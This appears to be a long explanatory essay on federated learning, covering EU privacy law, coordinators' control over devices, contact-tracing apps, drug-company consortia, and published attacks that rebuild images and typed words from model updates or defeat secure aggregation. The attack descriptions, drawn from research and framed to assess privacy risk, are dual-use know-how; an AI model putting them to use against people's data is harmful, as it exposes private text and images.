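Whether companies can escape privacy law in the way Yew and colleagues describe depends on how the law defines personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines it as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) restates the rule that deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

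The messages on a phone are clearly personal data, even if they never leave it. An update is probably personal data too, as long as the coordinator can tell which phone sent it. In the earlier example, the coordinator could work out phone A's average from its update. The sum of several thousand updates, with noise added, is much less likely to be personal data.

The main guidance on finished models is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to judge this case by case. Federated learning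 does not guarantee anonymity, because a model can memorise text wherever it is trained. Well-chosen differential privacy helps a good deal.

European law covers more of this than the critics' argument suggests. In 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can share legal responsibility for processing personal data without having access to it. A company that sends phones a program to train on their owners' messages can hardly avoid responsibility because it never read them. The board also says in its opinion that the GDPR applies again when somebody uses an anonymous model on personal data. If an insurer gives Dana a score, the score is personal data about her. But she has no say over the earlier stage, when the company learned the pattern from other people.

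Federated learning gives organisations more room to avoid laws that depend on possession of data. Yew and colleagues cite the Illinois law that applies to organisations that collect or possess biometric information, such as face scans.

Europe may yet change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under one amendment, data would not have counted as personal for an organisation merely because someone else could use it to identify a person. The Commission cited a September 2025 ruling in which, according to IAPP (2026), the Court of Justice affirmed that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can be personal data in certain circumstances.

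Supporters of the change think the existing rule covers too much. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the legal test to be whether the particular organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Murphy and Shrishak fear that companies would then use privacy techniques to avoid having to consider people's rights at all, leaving harms to groups even further outside the law. The change would make it easier for a coordinator that receives only sums of updates to argue that it holds no personal data.

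The critics are winning on this point for now. A draft by the member states removed the new definition in February 2026, and on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current one. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing it, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026). Negotiations on the final text cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its position, and the wider dispute continues. On 19 November, a year after the Commission published its proposal, a coalition of civil society groups, unions and others urged lawmakers not to weaken people's rights for the sake of simpler rules (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

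Another part of the Council's position may matter more for federated learning. According to the campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), it would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent, by presuming that they have a legitimate interest. noyb is an interested party, and it concedes that the text refers to people's existing right to object, though it considers such safeguards empty. If noyb's reading is right, companies would have less reason to disguise their use of personal data or to adopt federated learning, because they could use the data openly.

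### How far the criticism reaches

Supporters can therefore reply that the critics are comparing federated learning with the wrong alternative. Yew and colleagues worry about data that a company would otherwise leave alone, but a company that wants the data may copy it. In that case, federated learning removes a readable central store, and the people the data describes are better off. Amazon's drivers, for instance, already have cameras in their vans.

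The reply fails where companies process the data only because the technique exists. Google and Mastercard might have been unwilling to exchange readable lists of customers, and a company afraid to film its workers' eyes might agree to do so if the recordings stayed on a device. Outsiders can seldom know what a company would have done otherwise, but they can at least ask whether it was already collecting the data and whether it stopped when it adopted federated learning.

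A keyboard is the hardest case for the critics. A next-word model learns that "happy" often comes before "birthday". It runs on the user's phone and shows its suggestions to the user, who can ignore them. If the training has adequate differential privacy, nobody can use the model to single out a contributor. Patterns learned from some people do affect others, but usually by making their suggestions slightly better. It would be a stretch to call this surveillance in any sense worth worrying about. A tumour-outlining model is similar, since the hospital would examine the patient anyway.

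The critics agree that how a model is used matters more than the technique. Yew and colleagues say they are criticizing the law rather than any flaw in the cryptography, and they describe uses they approve of. Since 2013, employers in Boston have several times pooled encrypted wage data to measure pay gaps by race and gender. The contributors knew in advance which data and calculations the study would use, and chose to submit their data for that purpose. Learning about groups can also reveal discrimination. Experts convened by the non-profit Partnership on AI for *Eyes Off My Data* saw value in carefully collecting demographic data to find harms to particular groups, though they thought collecting it privately would not be enough on its own to deal with algorithmic bias.

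Van Daalen, Jacquemin and colleagues (2025), who work on medical data, reach a similar view in *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning*. They hold that a project preserves privacy only if its training, the use of its model, its choice of technique and its aim all do. They argue that engineers concentrate on preventing leaks partly because leaks hurt the organisations that hold the data. The researchers would rather judge projects by the harm they do to people. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, a 2023 taxonomy of AI privacy risks based on 321 documented incidents, concludes that methods such as federated learning and differential privacy address only some of the risks.

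The technique still matters, because it can lower the cost of a harmful use, remove a legal obstacle to it and give it a reassuring name. Yew and colleagues would therefore extend to anonymous data the rule that a company may use data only for a stated purpose, and make companies owe a duty to everyone they use a system on, including people whose data they never had.

The criticism is strongest where an organisation uses the model to make decisions about people who cannot easily refuse, as in the warehouse or Dana's insurance. It also applies to any system that makes a phone search its owner's files on someone else's behalf. It applies to targeted advertising too, though less strongly if the alternative is tracking by cookies. It is weak when applied to next-word prediction or tumour outlining. Google's first use of federated learning falls in between, because it improved the keyboard's search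 suggestions, which helped the person typing and also gave people more reason to search with Google.

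## The case that control passes to whoever runs the training

Google's engineers decided that the company's keyboard should learn which search suggestions people tap, and federated learning gave users no part in that decision. Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, thinks the largest technology companies can increasingly hold power without stores of personal data, because they control the systems that determine what millions of devices compute.

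### How a protocol can replace a database

A protocol is a set of rules that lets separate machines work together, as in federated averaging. Veale (2025), in *Some commonly held but shaky assumptions about data, privacy and power*, argues that in the right conditions "the ability to orchestrate a protocol" can replace data. He wrote the chapter for competition lawyers, who often treat a company's data as the source of its market power. In his view, this data can matter less than the ability to run experiments on people and change what they see. He also thinks data is "increasingly unimportant" to large firms, because they have invested in techniques that let them analyse, learn and even target advertisements across many devices without first collecting the data.

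A company usually wants people's messages in order to answer questions, such as which word most often comes next. It can get the answers by running programs on a central store of messages, or by sending the same programs to the phones that hold the messages and collecting the combined results. Whoever chooses the programs and can keep sending new ones therefore gets most of the value of a central store without having one.

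One company might have ten billion sentences that people typed in 2024 but no keyboard, while another has stored no sentences but supplies the keyboard on a billion phones. The first company can train a good model today and look up any example that goes wrong, but its sentences are ageing and it can't find out whether anyone likes the model's suggestions. The keyboard company can train on what people typed this week, try two versions of the model on different phones and ship the one people prefer. If a competition authority ordered the keyboard company to share its data with rivals, it would have almost nothing to hand over.

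The replacement is imperfect. Meta found federated development several orders of magnitude slower than development in a data centre, Apple still needed a central store for its simulations, and phones have been able to train only small models. Veale's claim is convincing for features that learn from how people behave on their devices, but much less so for large language models.

The argument also depends on a condition that Veale states himself. A company controls its own database, but the owner of a phone can switch a feature off, delete the app or send back nonsense. A company that relies on a protocol therefore needs "the ability to force users to adhere" to it. It might have this because it controls the phone's operating system, or because people need its app for other reasons. It could also use cryptographic proofs or protected hardware to confirm that a phone is profiling its owner in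 the way the firm wants, as Veale describes in his slides, *Knowing without Seeing*. Engineers usually offer these tools as a way to hold companies to their promises, but companies can also use them to enforce their own rules on users.

A company can train a shared model without forcing people to take part, as long as enough of them don't object. If three quarters of the people whose phones were available for Google's Japanese keyboard model had refused, Google would still have had slightly more phones than it used. One person's refusal therefore makes no difference to the training. But advertising that runs on the device can influence only people whose phones take part, which gives the company a reason to make refusing difficult.

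Privacy law mostly treats people as the subjects of a computation, but in a federated system their devices also help carry it out. In *Rights for Those Who Unwillingly, Unknowingly and Unidentifiably Compute!* (2025), Veale asks whether people bear some responsibility if the result is ethically questionable, and whether the law should help them refuse. Someone might be happy to improve a keyboard but object strongly to helping train a model that flags benefit claimants for investigation, even if nobody could learn anything about that person from it. Stronger anonymisation would not answer this objection, because it is to the model's purpose.

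### What the coordinator decides

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) divides a federated project into seven stages, from formulating the problem to deploying the model. When the project runs on consumer phones, one company usually controls all seven stages.

Whoever runs the training first chooses the task, which probably matters more than anything that follows. The same typing history could train a model to predict the next word or whether the writer is looking for a new job. Secure aggregation and added noise would work equally well in both cases.

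The coordinator then writes the program that each phone runs. The program determines which records the phone reads, how long it trains and what it sends back. Veale notes that people have no practical way to check what code is running on their devices, especially on closed systems such as the iPhone. He gives the example of a dating service that finds matches among users' encrypted profiles, which no single server can read. Someone still has to write the formula for a good match, and that person influences who meets whom.

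The coordinator can change the result by selecting which devices take part, even if it never sees a training example. In the earlier illustration, three phones moved a model from 1.0 up to 1.05. Suppose the coordinator drops phone C because it is slow. The other two phones, with 10 and 30 examples, returned 1.2 and 0.9, so the weighted average is 0.975. The model now moves down instead of up because of a speed rule that the phones' owners don't know about.

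The coordinator first decides whether devices take part by default. Apple's speech experiment used only phones whose owners had joined its data collection programme. A company can instead include everyone who has not objected. Since most people leave their settings alone, this choice affects who takes part more than anything the owners do.

The coordinator also chooses the rule for combining updates. Weighting by the number of examples, as federated averaging does, favours heavy users, and the resulting model may work badly for people unlike them. Yuan, Wang and Brinton (2023), in *Digital Ethics in Federated Learning*, point out that a client receives only the combined model and may not know how the coordinator produced it. They call the server the "owner, leader, and manager" of the system. They also mention taking the model away from clients that contribute less than expected, as a possible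 penalty. The coordinator would then set the expectation and judge whether each client had met it.

When training ends, each phone may receive a copy of the model to run, but the coordinator keeps the original. It can put the model into other products, license it or withhold it from competitors. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about contributors, but not what its owner does with it.

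Finally, the coordinator can end the programme. Google did this with much of its Privacy Sandbox, as Murphy and Shrishak recount. An advertising company that had spent years adapting to Topics could not keep it running in Google's browser.

This list also describes most commercial software. Nobody votes on how a spelling checker works, for example, but few people feel dominated by one. The coordinator's decisions give it power over people only if those people cannot refuse or go elsewhere.

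### What a Gboard user can refuse

Gboard users can refuse quite a lot. They can ignore its suggestions or install a different keyboard, which both Android and the iPhone allow. Gboard's privacy settings have also included an option to help improve typing for everyone, which users can turn off. Someone who never left their phone charging on unmetered wi-fi would have stayed out of the older training system by accident.

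In the systems Google has described, however, the owner must accept or refuse all tasks together and can't, for example, help with emoji but not with search suggestions. The owner also can't easily take back a contribution, because the coordinator has already averaged it with thousands of others. Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) note in *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* that removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is difficult anyway, and may be harder still when privacy techniques have processed the data.

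Calvi and colleagues also say that people often don't know that their devices take part in federated computation, and lack the technical capacity to object once they find out. The claim about capacity is too strong for Gboard, Google's keyboard, because anyone who finds the switch can use it. The claim about awareness is more plausible, and Yuan and colleagues use Gboard as their example of a product whose users tend not to know or care how the company combines their contributions.

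People who want to take part have no more say than people who refuse. Most of the phones available for the Japanese training never received any work, and the owners of those that did could not influence the task by contributing more. Owners' real leverage is that they can switch keyboards in a few minutes. Changing the operating system usually means buying another phone, which gave two companies leverage over governments in 2020.

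### Apple, Google and the contact-tracing apps

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted phone apps that could warn people who had been close to someone infected. Phones would broadcast changing codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and record the codes they received from other phones. In a centralised design, an infected person's phone uploaded the codes it had received, so the authority could work out who had met whom. In a decentralised design, it uploaded only the codes it had sent. Other phones downloaded these and checked for matches themselves, so no central body learned of the meetings.

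Veale, who helped design a decentralised protocol called DP-3T, gives this account in an essay in *Data Justice and COVID-19* (2020). Apple normally restricts Bluetooth when an app is not on the screen, partly to stop companies from tracking people. Apps modelled on Singapore's therefore worked on an iPhone only if the owner kept the app open and the phone unlocked in a pocket. On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google announced an interface that would let public health apps use Bluetooth in the background. They said they had based it on DP-3T, and they deliberately left out the function a centralised app would need to get the list of codes the phone had received.

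France had wanted a centralised system and called Apple's decision an attack on its sovereignty. The National Health Service (NHS) in England also wanted one, partly because tests were scarce, so it planned to let people report their own symptoms and thought central data would help it detect false reports. It abandoned its app in June 2020. According to the law professor Lilian Edwards, in the same collection, the head of the testing programme had just said that the app detected only 4 per cent of Apple phones. By then, almost every other European country with an app had adopted the two companies' approach.

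Apple and Google went on setting the terms after governments had signed up. In April 2021 they rejected an update to the NHS app for breaching their app stores' privacy rules, a decision that spiked's *How privacy activists sold our sovereignty* (2021) complained about. The update would have asked people who tested positive to share a list of the places they had checked in to. Hoepman's *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* stresses that the companies had put most of the system into the phone's operating system instead of the app. A health authority could write its own app, but it could not alter the part in the operating system.

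The episode did not involve training a model, but it clearly shows that controlling data does not require holding it. Apple and Google decided what elected governments could do with contact data that the companies did not hold. They probably decided well. The European Parliament and Europe's privacy regulators had also preferred decentralised designs, and a central record of who meets whom would have been dangerous to create in a hurry. Veale makes his criticism even though the companies chose a design based on his own.

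Nobody tested the limits of the companies' power, either. Veale remarks that "sovereignty was mourned before any of its traditional tools were even reached for", meaning that governments complained to Apple without trying to pass a law. Apple was also not the only cause of the British failure. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, connects the app's history to the consolidation of the market for phone software, but also to a centralised public health service and a decade of budget cuts.

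### When the clients can bargain

The institutions in cross-silo training have lawyers and something to bargain with. MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with European Union support, brought together ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis. Their combined confidential records of how chemical compounds had behaved in laboratory tests covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. The companies wanted to predict how new molecules would behave without showing each other what they were working on.

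The drug companies jointly trained the first layers of a neural network, which turn a molecule's structure into a description useful for many predictions. Each company then trained the final layers privately on its own laboratory tests, so it could set its own prediction tasks without having to tell the others what its tests measured. Owkin, a French AI company, supplied the platform. At the end, each company had the shared layers and its own private ones.

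According to the partners' published results, all ten companies got better predictions overall than from their own data alone. The gains were largest for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and clears a drug, and they tailed off as the pool of data grew. The companies had agreed on the purpose, and they kept the resulting models. Owkin ran much of the system but did not gain anything like Google's position, because its clients could have hired someone else.

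MELLODDY spread control among ten drug companies, most of them very large. A small company outside the group got nothing from the shared model, and patients had no say in which diseases the members worked on. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and make a related criticism, that the papers tend to cover only a server and its clients. When the client is a hospital, this leaves out the patients, doctors and administrators whom the model also affects.

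Institutions also do not always bargain as equals. In September 2025 the American drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which gives small biotechnology firms access to models trained on Lilly's research data. In return, the firms contribute to further training through a federated system that keeps their compounds hidden from Lilly. A small firm may gain a great deal, because it could never afford to generate so much data itself. But Lilly chose the models and wrote the terms, so the firms' position is closer to a Gboard user's than to Bayer's in MELLODDY.

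Weak participants do better if someone bargains for them, but phone owners have nothing comparable to the association that represented Danish sugar beet growers. Veale's slides describe how Denmark reorganised its sugar beet market after the European Union cut subsidies. There was only one buyer, and 80 per cent of the farmers surveyed worried about keeping their bids secret, since the buyer could use them to drive down prices. A nationwide auction used cryptography to calculate the market price without revealing anyone's bid. The growers' association helped to run the computation, so the farmers did not have to rely on the buyer's word.

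### Free software and its limits

In principle, anyone can become a coordinator. Frameworks such as Flower and NVIDIA FLARE are free to download, and a group of hospitals can run one without Google's help or permission. For institutions this is a good answer to Veale, because the members own their computers, can read the code, and can start again with another organiser if they fall out with the first.

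Free software is a poor answer for phones, as contact tracing showed. DP-3T was open from the start and backed by eight universities, but its apps could not run properly on iPhones until Apple allowed background Bluetooth. A rival to Google's training system would likewise need an app on millions of phones and permission to run while the owner sleeps, and free software provides neither.

Murphy and Shrishak argue that advanced privacy techniques take so many resources that only a few large companies can use them at scale, and that these companies already control the browsers, app stores and operating systems. Calvi and colleagues expect companies that control devices, such as Google and Apple, to push for federated methods because they would gain the most and lose the least. Calvi and colleagues also warn that the most powerful companies would find it easiest to anonymise their data and so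 escape European data protection law. Smaller organisations can also use federated learning, as the hospitals in the EXAM and brain tumour projects did, but each hospital already had its own data and computers. The warning about large companies therefore applies mainly to consumer devices.

### What European law gives the owner of a device

European law already treats organising a computation as a kind of control. Besides the ruling on Facebook pages, Veale cites a 2018 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a community of Jehovah's Witnesses shared responsibility for notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if the community never saw them.

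A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. Veale thinks that for systems like these it will be either consent, which people can withdraw, or the company's legitimate interests, which they can object to. On his reading, the company has to build a way to refuse into the device, because it cannot reach the data to carry out a refusal itself. People's ability to exercise their rights therefore depends on how the device is designed. Veale reports, for example, that Apple refused people access to their Siri recordings, saying that its design did not allow it.

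The EU's older ePrivacy rules, best known for cookie banners, probably bear most directly on federated learning. They generally require consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or accesses information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. It is hard to argue that training a model for everyone else's benefit is strictly necessary to help one person type. The European Data Protection Board has said the rule can also cover information that a device produces locally and then passes on. But the proposed Digital Omnibus would relax the consent rules for cookies, and Murphy and Shrishak expect this to reduce the legal pressure on dominant advertising companies.

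The Digital Markets Act (DMA) targets market power by imposing duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms such as Google and Apple. In draft guidelines, the European Commission and European Data Protection Board (2025) describe its purpose as keeping digital markets fair and open to challenge. Gatekeepers must let people change certain default apps and install rival app stores. They must also let other companies use the same operating system features that their own services use, which is roughly what France wanted from Apple in 2020. A rival coordinator could cite this duty to request background access on iPhones, although Apple may still take measures to protect the system's security.

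The act also entitles people to take their data elsewhere. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the DMA, says the draft guidelines interpret this broadly enough to cover data on the user's device. It objects that this creates security and privacy risks for users and for anyone else whose data is on the device, and that users would not foresee or understand some of these risks. If the broad interpretation stands, a gatekeeper could not avoid the duty by leaving the data on the phone. But one person's typing history is of little use to a competitor, because the value comes from combining millions of them. None of these duties lets someone keep using a service while refusing one particular computation.

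The Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products such as smart televisions, watches and vacuum cleaners, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *EU Data Act Comes into Force* (2025). It gives users a right to the data that the manufacturer holds or can easily obtain, and it allows the manufacturer to use non-personal data only under a contract with the user. If a smart watch maker wants to train a model, that contract could in principle offer a real choice, but more likely it will be a page of terms that the buyer accepts in order to start the watch. The provision may also change, since the European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* recommends replacing it with a separate one.

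Calvi and colleagues propose a right to be told that federated processing is taking place and to opt out of it. They add that this right would weaken the companies that own the devices. A training run needs so few phones that the opt-out alone would change little. Requiring consent first would do more, because the company would then have to persuade people that the task was worth helping with.

### When running the training becomes control

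The coordinator gains lasting control when participants cannot leave without losing something else they need and the finished product stays with the coordinator. Both conditions held for the governments that wanted contact-tracing apps. The members of MELLODDY, however, could have withdrawn and carried on making drugs, and they kept the finished model. Gboard's users can leave easily, but the model stays with Google.

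It also matters who can change the purpose later. The members of a consortium can write the task into a contract, so a new task needs a new agreement. A company that has permission to train on people's phones can later send those phones a different task, and most owners will never hear of it. A keyboard system that now trains next-word prediction is therefore more worrying than its present use suggests, because it could train something its users would have refused.

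Google and Apple had most of this control before federated learning because they already supplied the phones and the software. They also used to hold the data, and people are better off where the companies no longer hold it. The control is new where an organisation could not have obtained the data without promising to leave it in place, as with an employer that wants readings from its workers' bodies. In those cases, a regulator that asks only where the records are stored will overlook the organisation that decides how to use them.

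## What the coordinator can learn from what devices send

The organisation that runs the training receives model updates from every phone or hospital that takes part. Leaving the data where it is protects people only if the coordinator cannot reconstruct it from these updates. Researchers have shown since 2019 that it sometimes can. How much it can recover depends mostly on the kind of model and on how many people's updates are combined.

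### Why an update gives data away

Training adjusts a model to improve its results on the examples, so the change contains information about them. A next-word model usually has some parameters for each word in its vocabulary that change only if that word occurs in the text. Anyone who sees which of these parameters changed can list the words the person typed. Engineers at Google described this problem early on, in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016).

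An update can reveal a picture just as directly. In the simplest image models, each neuron in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a number called the bias. The training program calculates a change for each weight, equal to the pixel's brightness multiplied by some factor, and a change for the bias, equal to the factor alone. Suppose a picture has three pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the factor is −0.4. The phone sends −0.08, −0.36 and −0.20 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the fourth gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which is the original picture.

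If the phone trained on several pictures at once, the same division usually gives a blend of them. But a very common type of neuron switches off for any picture that does not push its total above zero, and that picture then has no effect on the neuron's weights. In a layer of a thousand neurons, some may respond to only one picture in the batch, and for each of those neurons the division recovers that picture exactly.

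### Rebuilding images

Most image models are more complicated than this, so an attacker has to search for the picture instead of calculating it. Zhu and colleagues introduced this method, known as gradient inversion, in 2019. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the update it would have produced, and compares that with the update the phone sent. The attacker then adjusts the noise to make the two updates more alike, and repeats this thousands of times. If the search succeeds, the noise gradually turns into the phone's picture. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues got much better results on larger images and deeper networks by comparing the direction of the two updates and favouring guesses in which neighbouring pixels look alike, as they do in photographs.

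The coordinator is well placed to do this because it has both the model and the update. It can even do so while following the protocol, in which case it is called honest-but-curious, whereas a malicious coordinator breaks the protocol to learn more. Daly and colleagues explain that, in practice, an honest-but-curious coordinator represents an attacker who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot change the programs running there.

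Gradient inversion is less dangerous for most modern image models than early demonstrations made it look. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested an honest-but-curious coordinator under very favourable conditions: one client, one image, one training step and a correct label. Attacks on three programs that find objects in photographs still produced only noise or a faint wash of colour. Among five modern image classifiers in their standard form, attacks recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, and that structure disappeared when the client trained on two images instead of one.

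Most of these researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that makes federated learning software, so they have an interest in the result. But they strengthened the attack before concluding that it failed, and they list the cases in which it worked, including an older network design and models adapted to very small images. They also warn that hospitals often use small networks and low-resolution images, much like the models they found vulnerable. They tested only one target image in each setting, and they didn't give the attacker another model trained on similar pictures, though having one can make the attack considerably stronger.

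A coordinator does far better against a simple network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, started with the division trick. Each time they recovered a picture, they subtracted its contribution from the update. This often left another neuron with a contribution from only one picture, so they could recover that one too. From a single update, and without interfering with the model, they recovered 99.7 per cent of the pictures in batches of 64, 94.7 per cent in batches of 128 and 17.5 per cent in batches of 256. Their network was untrained and had only two layers. The method also needs a first layer in which every neuron is connected to every pixel, which most modern image models don't have.

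These results are compatible because how much an update reveals depends largely on the model's design. The coordinator chooses the design, so it also chooses how exposed the participants are, usually without their knowing that there was a choice.

Uncertainty about the risk has already affected hospitals. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the models trained at each site might contain sensitive information, which another participant could reconstruct with some difficulty. The project ended without an extension. The authority had good reason to worry about the other participant as well as the coordinator, because when only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to recover exactly what the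 other sent.

### Recovering what people type

An attacker can adjust pixels gradually but not words, because no word is halfway between "doing" and "cow". Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, tried the image method on two short sentences, "how are you doing" and "where are you going", and it produced "how are sure cow" and "haha where are Tell van".

They found a much easier method for Gboard's next-word model, which they extracted from the app. The model chose from a dictionary of 9,502 words, and each word had a bias that made the model more or less likely to suggest it. The gradient for the bias of word $k$ is

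$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial b_k} = \sum_t \left(p_{t,k} - y_{t,k}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on the text and $b_k$ is the bias. The model gave word $k$ the probability $p_{t,k}$ at position $t$, and $y_{t,k}$ is 1 if the person typed that word there and 0 otherwise. For a word the person never typed, every term is a positive probability, so training lowers the bias. For a word the person did type, one term is a small probability minus 1, which usually outweighs all the others, so training raises the bias. The coordinator can therefore list the words someone typed just by seeing which biases went up. When Suliman and Leith trained the model for one step on "learning online is not so private", only the biases for those six words went up.

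Suliman and Leith used the updated model to put the words in order, since it had just trained on the sentences. They started a sentence with one of the recovered words, then repeatedly added the recovered word that the model rated most likely to come next, until the sentence was complete. This produced too many sentences, so they kept the ones whose probability had increased the most during training.

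Suliman and Leith simulated phones that each trained on between 16 and 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages, and the coordinator saw each phone's update separately. The attack recovered the words with high accuracy, and neither the number of sentences nor the length of training made much difference. It recovered the word order better when the phone made more passes over its text, up to 1,000, which is probably far more than a real phone would make. After a single pass, Suliman and Leith could still sometimes recover good sentences by amplifying the update before using it.

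*The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that federated averaging lets the coordinator see the model only before and after a phone's training, not the steps in between. This common reassurance may well hold for pictures, but for a next-word model, extra training steps on the phone helped the attacker, because they fitted the model more closely to the person's own sentences.

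Suliman and Leith attacked copies of the model that they had trained themselves and did not intercept anybody's real updates. Words outside the dictionary, such as unusual names and slang, appeared only as a marker for an unknown word. This hides some of the most identifying parts of a message, but a list of ordinary words can still show that someone has been writing about an illness or a divorce.

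Gboard's users relied mainly on company policy for protection from this attack. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper, the company's federated learning service does not log individual updates or let anyone look at them. It enforces this with access controls, code reviews and a rule that some actions need more than one person's approval. Suliman and Leith had warned that Google usually labels data from Android phones with an identifier that can be linked to the owner's account. Zhang and colleagues say that the federated service receives no such identifier and discards network addresses before combining the updates. These are sensible precautions, but users have to trust that Google follows them.

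### Sentences inside a sum

Adding many updates together makes it harder to recover data from them, and researchers have been studying how many are needed to protect the data. Most work on language models still assumes an attacker at the server. For example, *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) searches for the few candidate sentences that best explain an update. This works better than earlier methods on longer texts and larger batches.

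*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by another participant instead of the coordinator. Every client receives the model before and after each round, so any of them can calculate the average update and remove its own share. The researchers proposed likely sentences, checked whether the remaining total contained each one's contribution, subtracted the contributions of those that passed and searched again. In one test, four clients had each trained on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The first search recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more rounds of subtracting and searching brought the total to 100, with no false sentences.

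At best, the attack recovered 80.2 per cent of the sentences, from a sum so large that earlier methods could not recover any exactly. With 512 very short sentences it recovered a little over 40 per cent, and the share fell towards zero as the sum grew further. The full attack works on only one family of language models. It is also less reliable for long passages. When sentences were 96 tokens long, a third of those it accepted were wrong.

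A coordinator that sees only totals would have the same information as this attacker. The danger is therefore greatest when a few institutions adapt a language model to confidential text, as law firms or hospitals might, and much smaller on phones. If each of the 6,500 phones in a round of Google's Japanese training had contributed one ten-word sentence, the sum would have covered 65,000 words, about as much text as the largest sum in these experiments. The comparison is rough because Google's model was of a different type, but combining updates from many phones evidently protects their users, provided the coordinator looks only at the total.

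### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation is a way to let the coordinator see only the sum of the devices' updates. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 40 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 25 for B and C. One phone in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.

| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
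|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 +13 | 58 |
| B | 7 | −40 +25 | −8 |
| C | 9 | −13 −25 | −29 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The coordinator receives 58, −8 and −29, which add up to 21, the same total as the real updates. The phones do the arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers that wraps round like a clock. If the range is 0 to 99, they send 58, 92 and 71, which add up to 221, or 21 after wrapping. Since a mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, the coordinator learns nothing about phone A's update from the 58.

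Phones often go offline in the middle of a round, and then the masks no longer cancel. If phone C disappears, the coordinator receives only 58 and −8, which add up to 50 instead of 12. To handle this, Bonawitz and colleagues had every phone split its secrets into pieces beforehand and give one piece to each of the others. If enough of the remaining phones send in their pieces, the coordinator can work out C's masks, 13 and 25, and subtract them from 50 to get 12.

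This repair would let a coordinator pretend that phone C had dropped out, collect its masks, and use them to recover C's value of 9 from the −29 it sent. Each phone therefore also adds a private mask. For any given phone, the others will help remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both. Requiring more than half of them to cooperate is enough if the coordinator follows the protocol, but the figure rises to two thirds if it may lie about which phones have dropped out.

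With this protection, the coordinator can learn that somebody in the round typed a particular word but not who. An employee, a thief or a police force that obtained the stored updates would find only masked numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that, with about a thousand phones training a model with a million parameters, the protection would make each phone send 1.73 times as much data.

Google took several years to bring secure aggregation to Gboard's language models. In 2022 Suliman and Leith noted that Gboard still did not use it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google launched its first language model that combined secure aggregation with differential privacy in June 2023, for next-word prediction in American English.

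### What a malicious coordinator can do

Secure aggregation relies on the total covering many real people, but the coordinator decides who is in the group. The coordinator could put phone A in a round with two devices of its own, both set to send updates of 0. The masks would cancel, and the total would be phone A's update, 5. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

Phone A has no good way of noticing this, because phones cannot contact each other directly and all their messages, including the ones that set up the masks, pass through the coordinator. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted from the start that a coordinator could impersonate phones at this stage. They argued that this was almost unavoidable unless phones had some independent way to identify one another, and that their protocol still protected against "anything less than an actively malicious attack by the server". Suliman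 and Leith argue that users still have to trust Google's servers if Google runs both the training server and the system that vouches for the phones. In 2024 Daly and colleagues at Google called a practical defence against fake clients an open problem.

To keep out networks of bots, Google checks that the devices joining a round are genuine, but this check does not protect a phone from fake devices that the coordinator itself has created.

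The coordinator can also cheat by altering the model. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed that a server can send different models to different phones in the same round and recover one phone's update from the total, however many others take part. For example, the server can give phones B and C a model in which the relevant neurons are always switched off. Their updates for those neurons are then 0, so the total for them is again phone A's update alone.

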